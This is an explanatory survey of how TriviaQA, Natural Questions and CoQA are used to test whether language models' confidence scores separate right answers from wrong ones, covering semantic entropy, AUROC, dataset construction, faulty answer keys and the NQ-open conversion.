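# TriviaQA, Natural Questions and CoQA as tests of whether question-answering models are reliable

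## How questions with known answers are used to test reliability

TriviaQA, Natural Questions and CoQA are three public collections of questions with known answers. TriviaQA holds quiz questions, Natural Questions holds queries that people typed into Google, and CoQA holds conversations about short passages of text. Researchers released them between 2017 and 2019 to measure how well computer programs answer questions. Those who study large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now also use the collections to test reliability. They put the questions to a model, mark its answers against the stored ones, and then check whether some measure of the model's confidence distinguishes the right answers from the wrong ones.

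This second use measures reliability, which here means whether anyone can tell which of a model's answers are correct. Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Suppose that two models each get 60 questions right out of 100. The first expresses the same confidence in every answer, so a user can't pick out the 40 errors. The second is much safer to rely on, because it shows low confidence on most of its errors and the user can look those questions up elsewhere.

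In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) had LLaMA, a language model from Meta, answer each TriviaQA question several times. It was right about 62% of the time. When they kept only the half of the questions on which its repeated answers agreed best, accuracy rose to around 90%. The model had not changed, and dropping half of the questions at random would have left accuracy at about 62%, so the whole gain came from choosing which answers to discard.

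Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, distinguish two properties of a good confidence score, ranking and calibration. A score ranks well if right answers tend to get higher values than wrong ones. It is calibrated if its values match the observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Neither property guarantees the other. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 0.6 on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that reports 0.9 on every right answer and 0.8 on every wrong one ranks perfectly but is badly calibrated, since none of the answers it gives 0.8 are right. Researchers using these three datasets mostly evaluate ranking. Lin and colleagues argue that overconfidence becomes the problem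 only once a score ranks answers usefully, and that a simple adjustment can calibrate the score afterwards.

### One question from start to finish

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) illustrate their method in *Semantic Uncertainty* with the question "What is the capital of France?" This question is easier than most in the datasets, but the numbers in the example are small enough to follow by hand.

A language model gives a probability to every possible string of words, and software samples an answer from that distribution. Sampling repeatedly for the same question produces a set of answers, which may differ. In the example, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1.

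A marking rule then compares the model's answer with the answer key, which is the reference answer or answers that the dataset stores for the question. Here the key is "Paris". Kuhn and colleagues used ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score from 0 to 1, and accepted any answer that scored above 0.3. "Paris" and "It's Paris" both pass, while "London" fails because it shares no word with the key. A rule that requires an exact match would also reject "It's Paris". Under either rule, each answer gets a correctness label of right or wrong.

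The confidence score must be computed from the model's behaviour alone, without the answer key. Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy, an uncertainty score (high when the model is unsure) that measures how widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings. Entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all the possibilities, which is 0.94 for the three strings above. But "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, so the method merges them into one meaning with probability 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.33. Had the second answer been "Rome", the score would have stayed at 0.94. Differences in wording alone therefore do not raise the score. A smaller language model decides which answers to merge by checking whether each implies the other, given the question.

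One question cannot show whether an uncertainty score works, because a single confident answer may be right by luck. Researchers therefore repeat the procedure over thousands of questions and summarize the results, usually with AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The largest model that Kuhn and colleagues tested, a version of Meta's OPT with 30 billion parameters, had an accuracy of 50.6% on TriviaQA and 82.3% on CoQA. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, so it was worse at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones on CoQA, even though the model made far fewer errors there.

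Papers differ in which answers they mark as correct or incorrect. Kuhn and colleagues generated one answer for marking, using a search that favours probable strings, and drew a separate set of samples to compute the uncertainty. Lin and colleagues drew 20 answers to each question and marked all of them. This led them to distinguish uncertainty, which is measured for the question as a whole, from confidence, which is measured for each answer. In the French example, the semantic entropy is 0.33 whether the model answers "Paris" or "London", but the confidence score can differ, for instance 0.9 for "Paris" and 0.1 for "London". Lin and colleagues found that confidence scores were generally better than uncertainty scores at predicting whether an individual answer was correct.

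Real questions, such as those in Natural Questions, are messier. One asks why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, and the answer key is "close quarters and poor hygiene". Lin and colleagues list ten answers from a model, including "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds" and "because it happened just as farming season began". The only word any of the ten shares with the key is "and", so the ROUGE-L rule would mark them all wrong. A useful uncertainty score should be high here, but versions that compared the answers differently gave different results. One treated answers as different only to the extent that they contradicted each other. The answers about birds and the farming season do not contradict each other, so this version gave low uncertainty even though the answers were mostly worthless. The version that checked whether answers implied one another gave high uncertainty.

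Scores based on disagreement among a model's sampled answers cannot detect errors that the model repeats consistently. If a model had learned that the capital of France is Lyon and answered "Lyon" ten times out of ten, its semantic entropy would be zero even though the answer would be marked wrong. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may miss factual errors that a model learned from its training text.

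### With and without a supporting text

In a closed-book test the model answers from memory, while in an open-book test the prompt includes a text that contains the answer. Kuhn and colleagues used TriviaQA for a closed-book test and CoQA for an open-book one. Their CoQA prompt contained the passage, the earlier questions in the conversation with their reference answers, and then the new question. Because the prompt used reference answers instead of the model's own, a mistake on one question could not carry over to the next. Their TriviaQA prompt contained ten solved quiz questions to show the expected format, and no supporting text. TriviaQA and Natural Questions both come with documents, so experimenters who run a closed-book test on either choose to leave them out.

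Whether a test is closed-book or open-book affects which errors a confidence score has to detect. A wrong closed-book answer usually means that the model has not stored the fact or has stored it incorrectly. A wrong open-book answer more often means that the model misread the passage, or that it worded a good answer in a way the marking rule did not recognise. A high AUROC on closed-book TriviaQA is therefore weak evidence that a score would detect a misreading.

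*Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (2026) tests an uncertainty score meant for answers that a model draws from a supplied text. It tests the score on CoQA and two other datasets, and uses closed-book TriviaQA, which supplies no text, as a negative control.

### Why researchers chose question answering

A reliability test needs a correctness label for every answer. Lin and colleagues used 21,553 questions across the three datasets, with 20 answers per question, which gave about 431,000 answers for each of the four models they tested. Most research groups could not have afforded to pay people to mark them all.

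Both founding papers cite ease of marking as a reason for using question answering. Kuhn and colleagues write that it makes the truth easier to establish "without expensive human evaluation" than vaguer tasks such as summarisation do, and that it is an important, high-stakes use of language models. Lin and colleagues also cite simplicity of evaluation. Software can mark answers when the key is only a few words long. Kuhn's group relied on word overlap, while Lin's group prompted OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo to rate from 0 to 100 how well each answer agreed with the key. People then had to check only a sample, which was 99 answers per dataset for Lin's group.

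Questions with known answers are used mostly because they are convenient, and this limits what the results can support. An essay or a long piece of medical advice can be right in some sentences and wrong in others, and no dataset has a short answer key for it. Lin and colleagues concede that their evaluation stays within question answering because labels for open-ended conversation are hard to get. They also ask what uncertainty would mean for a request with many good responses, since variety among the samples would not then indicate a problem. It seems fair to treat results on these datasets as evidence about short factual answers, and to ask for separate evidence about anything longer.

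### How the three datasets came together

Kuhn and colleagues used the development split of CoQA, about 8,000 questions, and matched it with 8,000 questions from the training split of TriviaQA. A split is a part of a dataset reserved for a purpose such as training or testing. Lin and colleagues reused Kuhn and colleagues' code to prepare CoQA but took their TriviaQA questions from the validation split. They also added Natural Questions as a harder closed-book set, using the NQ-open version, which keeps only questions with a short answer and drops the Wikipedia page.

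Natural Questions was indeed harder than TriviaQA for both models. The 13-billion-parameter version of OPT got 26% of its TriviaQA answers right and 9% of its Natural Questions answers, while gpt-3.5-turbo got 87% and 63%. A harder set is particularly useful for the stronger model, because testing whether a score can be used to find errors requires a fair number of errors.

The table describes the three datasets as Lin and colleagues used them.

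| Dataset | Who wrote the questions | Text supplied to the model | Form of the answers | Split and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Quiz enthusiasts | None | A name or very short phrase | Validation, 9,960 |
| Natural Questions (NQ-open) | People searching Google | None | A short phrase, often a name or date | Validation, 3,610 |
| CoQA | Paid crowd workers, in conversation about a passage | The passage and the earlier turns | From one word to a free-form clause | Development, 7,983 |

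Later researchers have often adopted these choices unchanged. Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, prepared TriviaQA and Natural Questions the same way as Lin's group and arrived at the same 9,960 and 3,610 questions. This reuse makes results easier to compare across papers, but it also carries any bad question or faulty answer key in the original set into each new study.

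The datasets are still in regular use. Wang and Zhang compared 24 ways of estimating confidence on 500 questions from each of four datasets, including TriviaQA and CoQA. They tested four models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and used GPT-5.1 to grade the answers for TriviaQA and CoQA. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, used all three datasets and five others to test a hallucination detector, which flags answers likely to be false. They ran it on ten models, including GPT-4.1. Many other studies use only models with publicly downloadable weights, because they compute their scores from a model's internal states or token probabilities, which commercial services often withhold.

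Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, used TriviaQA and CoQA alongside tests of mathematics, coding and tool use, and asked whether a detector trained on some models would work on others. They also changed the labels so that answers such as "I don't know" count as truthful. The word-overlap rule of 2023 would mark such an answer wrong if the reference answer were, for example, "Paris".

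## TriviaQA: quiz questions and their answer lists

TriviaQA began as a reading test. In several earlier datasets, paid workers wrote each question while looking at the passage that held its answer, and the passage can shape the question's wording. For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) took questions that quiz enthusiasts had already written for other people, then looked for documents to go with them. Most researchers who test reliability on TriviaQA now leave out the documents and use only the questions and answer keys, which still reflect how they were collected.

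### How the builders collected the questions and documents

The researchers who built TriviaQA took question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites and dropped questions of fewer than four words, which were mostly too simple or too vague. To gather evidence, they searched Bing for each remaining question, without its answer. They removed the quiz sites and any page with "trivia", "question" or "answer" in its web address from the results, then downloaded the top ten remaining pages. They also ran TAGME, a program that recognises mentions of Wikipedia topics, on each question and added the matching Wikipedia articles. Finally, they discarded every document that did not contain the answer string.

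This left 95,956 question-answer pairs, with 40,478 different answers and 662,659 documents averaging 2,895 words each. The figure of about 650,000 often given for the dataset is the number of triples of a question, its answer and a piece of evidence.

The builders also released an unfiltered version with 110,495 pairs. The download page, University of Washington's *TriviaQA* (2017), recommends it for systems that must find their own documents, because some of its documents lack the answer. The filtered version has 14,539 (about 13%) fewer pairs and therefore favours facts that web pages state in the same words as the quiz answer. This probably makes it somewhat easier for a language model working from memory, since such models learn from similar pages.

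The filter on web addresses missed some quiz pages. In one copy of the data on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, the evidence for several baseball questions is a page titled "TRIVIA - SPORTS" that reprints quiz questions with their answers.

A sample of questions from the University of Washington is weighted heavily towards British topics. One question is about which county the cheeses yarg and gevrik come from, and another is about who played a factory boss in the soap opera *Coronation Street*. The answers to others depend on the date of the quiz, such as one about the "current" head of Marks & Spencer.

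The average question is 14 words long. Joshi and colleagues examined 200 questions and found that 73.5% named a specific kind of answer, such as a politician or a fragrant essential oil, while 34% referred to a period or date. These details usually narrow a question to one answer, so responses can be marked right or wrong, though later checks have found some ambiguous questions.

### Pages that contain the answer without answering the question

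TriviaQA's builders assumed that a document answers a question if it contains the answer string, a form of distant supervision. Nobody read all 662,659 documents to check this. For example, one question asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War. The answer is *The Guns of Navarone*. A page that describes *The Guns of Navarone* as a 1961 war film directed by J. Lee Thompson contains the right string, but a reader with only that page could not connect the film with the campaign.

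To find out how often the assumption held, one annotator checked 986 questions against their Wikipedia articles and 1,345 against web pages. The annotator was to answer if the documents contained the minimum facts needed, even if some clues in the question were missing, and otherwise to abstain. For example, one question asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement in Utah and founded Salt Lake City. A document that names Brigham Young as the city's founder is enough to answer it.

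The annotator's answers agreed with the answer key for 79.7% of the Wikipedia questions and 75.4% of the web questions. The builders made a verified subset of 1,975 question-document-answer triples from the questions answered correctly. BiDAF, the best program they tried, is a neural network that answers by copying a stretch of text from a document. With Wikipedia articles, its exact-match score was 40.3% on the full test set and 44.9% on the verified part. With web pages, the scores were 40.7% and 49.5%. Insufficient documents therefore explained only part of its poor performance.

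The paper calls the 79.7% "human performance", but the figure mainly measures how often the documents contain enough evidence to answer the question. When they didn't, the annotator had to abstain, even if they knew the answer. A closed-book model can therefore exceed this figure. In the test by Lin and colleagues, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 87%, though the two percentages are not strictly comparable because the questions and the marking rule were different. Comparing models with people at trivia would require asking people the same questions without any documents, which Joshi and colleagues did not do.

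### The answer key

About 93% of the answers are titles of Wikipedia articles. Many are names of people or places, but common words such as "barber" and "soup" also have articles. For all of these, the builders accepted the quiz site's answer and Wikipedia's aliases for the article (other names and spellings). Another 4% are numerical and 3% are free text, and for these the builders accepted only the answer that came with the question.

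The first record in Hugging Face's *trivia qa*, a user's copy of the dataset, asks: "Which American-born Sinclair won the Nobel Prize for Literature in 1930?" The key has five entries:

- Sinclair Lewis
- Harry Sinclair Lewis
- (Harry) Sinclair Lewis
- Lewis, (Harry) Sinclair
- Grace Hegger

The first four are useful, because a model that gives the author's full name should not lose the point. An autobiographical note among the documents in the same record confirms that Grace Hegger was Lewis's first wife. Her name is probably listed because Wikipedia redirected it to the article on Lewis. The key also lacks plain "Lewis", a natural reply to a question that already contains "Sinclair", so exact match would mark "Lewis" wrong and "Grace Hegger" right.

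Other keys in the two Hugging Face copies have similar faults.

| What the question asks | What the key contains | Good answer that fails exact match | Bad answer that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which William wrote *Lord of the Flies* | "Golding", also with "(surname)" or "(disambiguation)" after it | William Golding | None likely |
| Which Egyptian president was assassinated in 1981 | "sadat" only | Anwar Sadat | None likely |
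| The decade of *Billboard* magazine's first American hit chart | "30s" and four variants, such as "30-39" | 1930s | None likely |
| Who won an Academy Award for *The African Queen* | Eight entries, including "humphrey bogart" and misspellings of it | None obvious | Stephen Bogart; "tennis anyone" |
| The capital of Kenya | 14 entries, including "nairobi" | None obvious | "Capital of Kenya" |
| The vegetable on which an ancient Egyptian swore an oath | "onion its round shape symbolized eternity" | Onion | None likely |

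The Golding key seems to have been matched automatically. The quiz site gave only a surname, and the aliases apparently come from Wikipedia's page about the surname instead of the page about the novelist. For the onion key, the quiz site had added an explanation to its answer, and the whole sentence became the only accepted form.

The bad aliases probably do little harm, because a model is unlikely to answer "tennis anyone" to a question about an actor. The missing ones matter more, since "William Golding" and "1930s" are what a well-informed person would say. *What's in a Name?*, by Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, added aliases from a knowledge base, a structured database of facts, to the answer keys of TriviaQA and two other datasets, and exact-match scores rose on all three. The rise shows that models were giving names the original lists lacked. It doesn't prove that every newly accepted answer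 was right, because adding names can never lower an exact-match score.

Numerical answers can also have faulty alias lists. Scoring code for TriviaQA on Code Climate, a software review service, counts an answer as right if it equals any normalised alias (or a human annotator's answer, where there is one). One question asks for the distance between bases on a Little League baseball field. In the Hugging Face copy, the stored answer is "60 feet", but the alias list contains only "60 distance" and "sixty distance". If the original file has the same list, this code would mark the quiz site's own answer wrong.

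A looser marking rule fixes some of these problems and creates others. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) uses a substring match against the alias list. If that means accepting any answer that contains an alias, "William Golding" would pass because it contains "Golding". "Onion" would still fail because the only accepted form is longer than the answer. The rule would also accept "Gordon Brown" as the British general killed at Khartoum in 1885, because the key is "Gordon".

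### The builders' check of 100 wrong predictions

Joshi and colleagues randomly sampled 100 BiDAF predictions that had been marked wrong on the Wikipedia development questions and compared them with the documents by hand. In 19 cases, none of the documents contained the necessary evidence. In 3 cases the answer key was wrong, and in another 3 BiDAF had given a valid answer that was missing from the key. A further 12 predictions were partly right, such as "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars". Most of the rest were reading failures. In 15 cases, for example, the answer came after the first 800 words of the document, and the builders had cut off the text at that point.

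The 3% of cases with wrong keys, or 6% including those where a valid answer was missing, is not an error rate for TriviaQA's keys as a whole, because the sample of 100 contains only answers that the marking rule had rejected. It excludes wrong answers that were marked right because they matched a bad alias, and questions with incomplete keys for which BiDAF happened to choose the listed name.

The share also depends on how good the model is. If 300 keys in a set of 10,000 questions are so faulty that no right answer can match them, they account for 5% of the apparent errors of a model marked wrong on 6,000 questions, which is about BiDAF's failure rate. They account for 30% if the model is marked wrong on only 1,000. The share should therefore be measured separately for a stronger model, and the builders' 6 in 100 is likely to be far too low for it.

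BiDAF's method may also have hidden some gaps in the answer keys. BiDAF copied its answers from documents that contained an accepted form of the answer, whereas a chatbot chooses its own wording and so has more ways to give a valid answer that the key lacks. The sample is also small. Even for BiDAF's errors alone, 3 wrong keys in 100 is consistent with a true share from under 1% to about 8%.

### From a reading test to a closed-book test

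For closed-book tests, researchers usually download a version of TriviaQA labelled "nocontext", which has the questions and answer keys but not the documents. TriviaQA's builders randomly split the question-answer pairs into 80% for training, 10% for development (often called validation) and 10% for testing, and invited other teams to submit predictions for scoring on the test set. Researchers who score answers themselves therefore normally use training or validation questions, whose keys are public.

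The validation file repeats many questions. According to the dataset card, Hugging Face's *TriviaQA*, the standard version has 17,944 validation rows, made up of 9,951 questions with web pages and 7,993 with Wikipedia articles. Nearly all the Wikipedia questions are also in the web list, and when the documents are removed, each shared question appears as two identical rows. Lin and colleagues removed the duplicates and used the remaining 9,960 questions, nine more than the web list alone.

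Leaving the duplicates in would count nearly 8,000 questions twice and make the sample look almost twice its real size, so the margins of error would be too narrow. The duplicates would be a worse problem for anyone who trains a hallucination detector on a random part of the file and tests it on the rest, because many test questions would also be in the training part.

Researchers use different selections of TriviaQA questions. Kuhn's group used training questions, and Lin's used the full validation list. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) has a closed-book test with 7,993 validation questions, the same number as in the Wikipedia list. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) uses 3,842 validation questions. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) samples 10,000 questions each from the unfiltered web training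 and development files. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* uses 4,609 random questions, to match the size of another dataset in the same experiments.

A random sample of a few thousand validation questions should give about the same accuracy as the full list, within a percentage point or two. Using the unfiltered files could change the result more, because they include questions for which the builders' search found no page with the answer, and these may well be harder. Testing on the training questions is risky because developers may have trained the model on them, though they may also have trained it on the public validation questions.

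A score labelled "TriviaQA" may not come from a closed-book test. The *trivia qa* page for EvalScope, a software package for evaluating models, describes an open-book test with Wikipedia passages, so scores from that test should not be compared with closed-book results.

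## Natural Questions: search queries and their annotated answers

People who type a question into a search engine usually don't know the answer, so their wording gives less away than that of quiz writers, who know the answers and often include clues. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset that a team at Google built from such searches. Annotators looked for the answer to each query on a Wikipedia page, and about half of the time they recorded none. Reliability tests usually use NQ-open, which leaves those cases out.

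### From search log to question

Kwiatkowski and colleagues started with queries of at least eight words that several people had typed within a short period. They chose long queries because these are more complex and so make a harder test. Many long queries are not questions, so they used software to keep only those that matched one of five grammatical patterns. Two patterns covered queries that begin with "who", "when" or "where" and continue with a suitable verb, such as "who owned most of the railroads in the 1800s". The other three also allowed queries with no question word, such as "american comedian on have i got news for you". Together the patterns matched most real questions, apart from those beginning with "how to".

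The team then ran each query through Google and kept it if a Wikipedia page was in the top five results. The annotators received the query and the highest-ranked Wikipedia page.

In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) note that this reliance on a search tool biases the answers somewhat towards whatever the tool returns. They consider the clues in quiz questions a worse problem. A TriviaQA question about L. Frank Baum's house includes the clue that he wrote *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, whereas one in Natural Questions asks only what the "zip" in "zip code" stands for.

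Lee and colleagues also compared two ways of searching Wikipedia for evidence. On TriviaQA, a standard keyword search led to slightly more correct answers than a method that had learned to match questions with passages (47.1% against 45.0%). On Natural Questions, the learned method was clearly better (33.3% against 26.5%). A likely reason is that people who don't know the answer use fewer of the words in the text that contains it.

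### The annotator's three decisions

About 50 annotators did the work, spending 80 seconds on an average question. Each made up to three decisions in a row:

1. **Is it a good question?** The annotator decided this before seeing the page. A good question asks for a fact. A bad one is ambiguous, incomprehensible, a request for an opinion, or clearly based on a false assumption.
2. **Is there a long answer?** This is the earliest paragraph, table or list on the page that contains everything a reader needs to infer the answer. If the information was missing or spread over several paragraphs, the annotator marked "no answer".
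3. **Is there a short answer?** This is a name or phrase within the long answer, or several of them. The annotator could also mark "yes", "no" or no short answer.

The table shows how often each outcome occurred in the training data.

| Outcome | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bad question | 14% | No answer stored |
| No answer on the page | 37% | No answer stored |
| Long answer only | 13% | A paragraph on why Queen Elizabeth signed her name "Elizabeth R" |
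| Long and short answer | 35% | "jet-black", for the colour of John Wilkes Booth's hair |
| Long answer and yes or no | 1% | "No", for whether a phone can make calls in airplane mode |

The builders kept the 51% of questions with no answer because they saw deciding whether to answer as a core part of the task. In the original test, a program receives the question and the whole Wikipedia page, and has to return either an answer from the page or nothing.

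The dataset has 307,373 training questions, each annotated by one person. It also has 7,830 development questions and 7,842 test questions, each annotated by five people. Google keeps the test set hidden.

### How often the stored answers are right

To check the annotators' work, four experts judged a sample of 139 long answers. They first worked separately, then met to agree on a verdict for each answer, and they repeated the procedure for short answers. The experts were the paper's first four authors, who had also written the annotators' guidelines.

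| Experts' verdict | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 51% |
| Correct but debatable | 31% | 33% |
| Wrong | 10% | 16% |

An answer is "debatable" if one reasonable person could be satisfied with it while another could reasonably doubt it. For example, one user searched for the first person to see Earth from space. The annotator chose a passage describing Yuri Gagarin as the first human to travel into outer space. The experts thought Gagarin was probably the right answer, but the passage didn't prove it. His spacecraft might not have had a window, and "space" and "outer space" might not mean the same thing.

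Kwiatkowski and colleagues count debatable answers as high-quality in their 84% accuracy figure for short answers, though they accept that an annotator could reasonably have left these questions unanswered. The doubt about Gagarin hardly matters in a closed-book test, because it concerns only the passage. Other debatable cases are more troublesome. For example, one query asks which type of rock forms on the Earth's crust, and the chosen passage discusses both igneous and metamorphic rock. A model without the passage has no basis for predicting which answer the key will contain.

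The experts called an answer wrong if the passage gave no convincing evidence for it. For a query asking what Dorothy asked the Wizard of Oz, one annotator copied part of a sentence saying that she had to go to the Emerald City to ask for help. The sentence doesn't state her request and only implies that she wants to go home.

The 16% figure is based on 139 judgments, so the true share of wrong short answers could be anywhere from about 11% to 23%. The figure also excludes cases in which annotators overlooked an answer that was on the page.

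### What 25 annotators did with the same question

The builders also gave 302 questions to 25 annotators each, to find out how much people disagree. The most extreme variation in short answers came from the query "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle". Kwiatkowski and colleagues count 11 different correct answers to it. Six annotators chose "to the lungs", four chose "the lungs" and four chose "lungs". Another six thought this too vague and picked more precise phrases about the pulmonary valve and arteries. The last five decided that the page had no adequate short answer. (If each annotator marked only one phrase, this breakdown leaves room for nine different answers, so some may have marked several.)

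Such variation affects marking. Exact match ignores "the", so the answer "lungs" would match those of the eight annotators who chose "lungs" or "the lungs". If the answer key came from five of the 25 annotators, drawn at random, exact match would reject "lungs" about 12% of the time, because none of those eight would be among the five. If the key came from one annotator, drawn at random from the 20 who gave a short answer, the chance of rejection would be 60%.

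Annotators' answers to most questions vary much less than their answers to this one. On average, the most common short answer accounted for 64% of the short answers annotators gave to a question, and the top three accounted for 90%.

Annotators also disagreed about whether the page had an answer at all. Of the 139 long answers that the experts judged, 122 were for questions where at least 40% of the 25 annotators had found a long answer. The experts accepted 114 of those 122 (93%) but rejected more than a third of the other 17. The answer key is therefore more reliable when more annotators find an answer, much as a model is more likely to be right when its repeated answers agree.

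### The official scoring rule

The official scoring rule depends on how many of the five annotators gave an answer to the question. If at least two did, the program must give an answer that matches one of theirs. If fewer than two did, the program must return no answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues define the rule for long answers and treat short answers the same way.

For the query "when are hops added to the brewing process", for example, only five of the 25 annotators marked a short answer, and one of them chose "the boiling process". If the official five consisted of that annotator and four who marked nothing, the program would have to return nothing, because only one of the five gave an answer, and "the boiling process" would count as wrong. If another of the five had marked "during the boil", the program would have to answer with one of those two phrases, and a sensible paraphrase such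 as "while boiling" would count as wrong.

If the five were drawn at random from the 25, at least two of them would have a short answer in only about 25% of draws. In the other 75%, the right response to the hops question would be to return nothing.

A program can do well under this rule only by estimating how many people would find an answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues work out the best policy for a simple case, in which every annotator gives either the same answer or none. If a share *p* of annotators gives the answer, the chance that at least two out of five do so is

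1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ − 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴.

This reaches one half when *p* is about 0.31. The program should therefore answer whenever at least 31% of annotators would, even if most think the page has no answer.

Natural Questions applied the same rule to people and scored them with F1, a kind of average (the harmonic mean) of precision and recall. Precision is the share of given answers that are right, and recall is the share of answerable questions that get a right answer. On short answers, a single annotator had a precision of 63.4% and a recall of 52.6%, for an F1 of 57.5.

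They then pooled the answers of 20 annotators and scored the result against the answers of five others. This "super-annotator" returned nothing if fewer than eight of the 20 had given an answer, and otherwise returned the most common one. Its F1 was 75.7 for short answers, and pooling raised F1 for long answers from 73.4 to 87.2.

Much of the single annotator's shortfall probably comes from choosing a different phrase from the other five, or from disagreeing with them about whether to answer, so the score of 57.5 does not mean that a careful person gets nearly half of the questions wrong. For the same reason, beating one annotator on this test is a weaker achievement than it sounds. Programs had caught up with the single annotator by January 2021. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) lists short-answer scores of 59.3 and 57.4 for two of the best systems of the time.

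### How Natural Questions became NQ-open

Lee and colleagues wanted to test systems that search all of Wikipedia for evidence, so they had no use for a test that supplies the right page. They converted Natural Questions as follows:

1. They kept only questions with a short answer.
2. They removed answers of more than five tokens (roughly, words), because long answers often look like snippets of the page and not like standard answers.
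3. They discarded the Wikipedia page, which left a question and a list of accepted answers.
4. They set aside a random 10% of the remaining training questions for development. This gave 79,168 questions for training and 8,757 for development.
5. They used the original development questions as their test set, since the official test set was hidden. Of the 7,830 questions, 3,610 survived the filters.

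They also replaced the official scoring rule with exact match against any answer on the list.

Lee and colleagues call the 3,610 questions the test set, but Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for nq_open* lists them as the validation set and combines the other two parts into a training set of 87,925 questions. Results reported on the "NQ-open test set" and on the "validation set" are therefore probably for the same questions.

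The filters kept 46% of the development questions but only 29% of the training questions. *AmbigQA* (2020) attributes at least part of this gap to the number of annotators. A question was kept if any annotator gave a short answer, and each development question had five annotators. If half of all annotators would find a short answer to a question, it has a 50% chance of being kept with one annotator and a 97% chance with five (1 − 0.5⁵).

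The extra questions kept this way are the ones on which annotators were least likely to agree that there was an answer. For 33.9% of the 3,610 questions, or about 1,220, most of the five annotators gave no short answer. Because one annotator's answer was enough to keep a question, some of the others may even have rejected it as a bad question.

The hops question shows how NQ-open can conflict with the official rule. If five of the 25 annotators are drawn at random, exactly one has a short answer in about 46% of draws. In those draws, the official rule would count every answer as wrong. NQ-open would accept that one annotator's phrase if it was short enough, and would count a refusal to answer as wrong.

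Having five annotators also makes the answer lists longer, which hides the greater difficulty of the test questions. *AmbigQA* counts an average of 1.8 different accepted answers per test question and 1.2 per development question. One system in the paper, SpanSeqGen, scored 42.2% on the test questions and 42.0% on the development questions. When only the first answer on each list counted, its scores fell to 31.1% and 38.8%. About a quarter of the test answers marked right therefore matched only a later entry on the list.

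NQ-open's training questions have clearer answers on average than its 3,610 test questions, but their lists of accepted answers are shorter, so an exact-match rule is more likely to reject a good answer to a training question because of its wording. Researchers who train a hallucination detector on the training questions and evaluate it on the test questions should expect this mismatch.

### What the conversion discards

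The full training set takes up about 41 gigabytes, according to Google's download page, because every record includes the Wikipedia page the annotator saw. All of NQ-open takes up about 7 megabytes. Three of the things it leaves out affect its use as a test of reliability.

#### The Wikipedia page

The page often made clear what a vague query meant and what date the answer applied to. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition Systems Analyses and Lessons Learned* notes that the questions are often ambiguous without the page.

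In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) ran an early closed-book test on NQ-open. They trained versions of Google's T5 model, the best of which scored 35.2%. When they examined 150 answers that exact match had rejected, they found that 17 were to questions nobody could answer without knowing the date or the page. One asked who the Northern Ireland secretary was. The answer key listed Karen Bradley, but the model answered James Brokenshire, her predecessor. Such errors are weak evidence of whether the model's confidence was justified.

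*The Power of Noise* (2024) describes tests of systems that retrieve documents before answering. It adds the original pages to the collection because the answers and the copy of Wikipedia came from different dates. Its test set has 2,889 questions, so its scores are not directly comparable with scores on all 3,610.

*NanoKnow* (2026) reports closed-book and open-book tests of nanochat, a family of small language models. It likens the original passage to an "answer booklet", because the passage is tailored to the question, and likens passages from the models' training data to a textbook. An open-book test with the original passage is therefore easier than most real uses, where a system must work with whatever text it finds.

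#### The cases with no answer

Every question in NQ-open has at least one accepted answer, so a model can never be right to decline. This removes a large part of the difficulty of the original task. When Asai and Choi told ETC, a system they studied, whether each question had a long answer, a short answer or neither, its F1 for long answers rose from 75.8 to 84.6, well above the single annotator's 73.4. The system had been finding the right paragraphs but had trouble deciding when to return nothing. People also found this hard, and two annotators agreed on whether a question was answerable only 79% of the time.

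Adding the discarded questions to a closed-book test would not be enough to show whether a model declines when it should, because many of them have answers. Asai and Choi examined a sample of these questions and found six kinds. The last column of the table describes what a model could do without the page.

| Why the annotator recorded no answer | Example from Natural Questions | Could a closed-book model answer? |
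|---|---|---|
| The search returned an unsuitable page | When the second season of *This Is Us* came out on DVD | Yes: September 11, 2018 |
| The answer needs a long explanation | How a Bernese mountain dog differs from a Swiss one | Yes, but not in a few words |
| The answer combines several facts | How many Indian states have an international border | Yes |
| The query is not a clear question | "the judds love can build a bridge album" | No |
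| The question has a false premise | Which Harry Potter film came out in 2008 | Only by pointing out that none did |
| The annotator missed the answer | Who played Will Smith's girlfriend in *Independence Day* | Yes: Vivica A. Fox |

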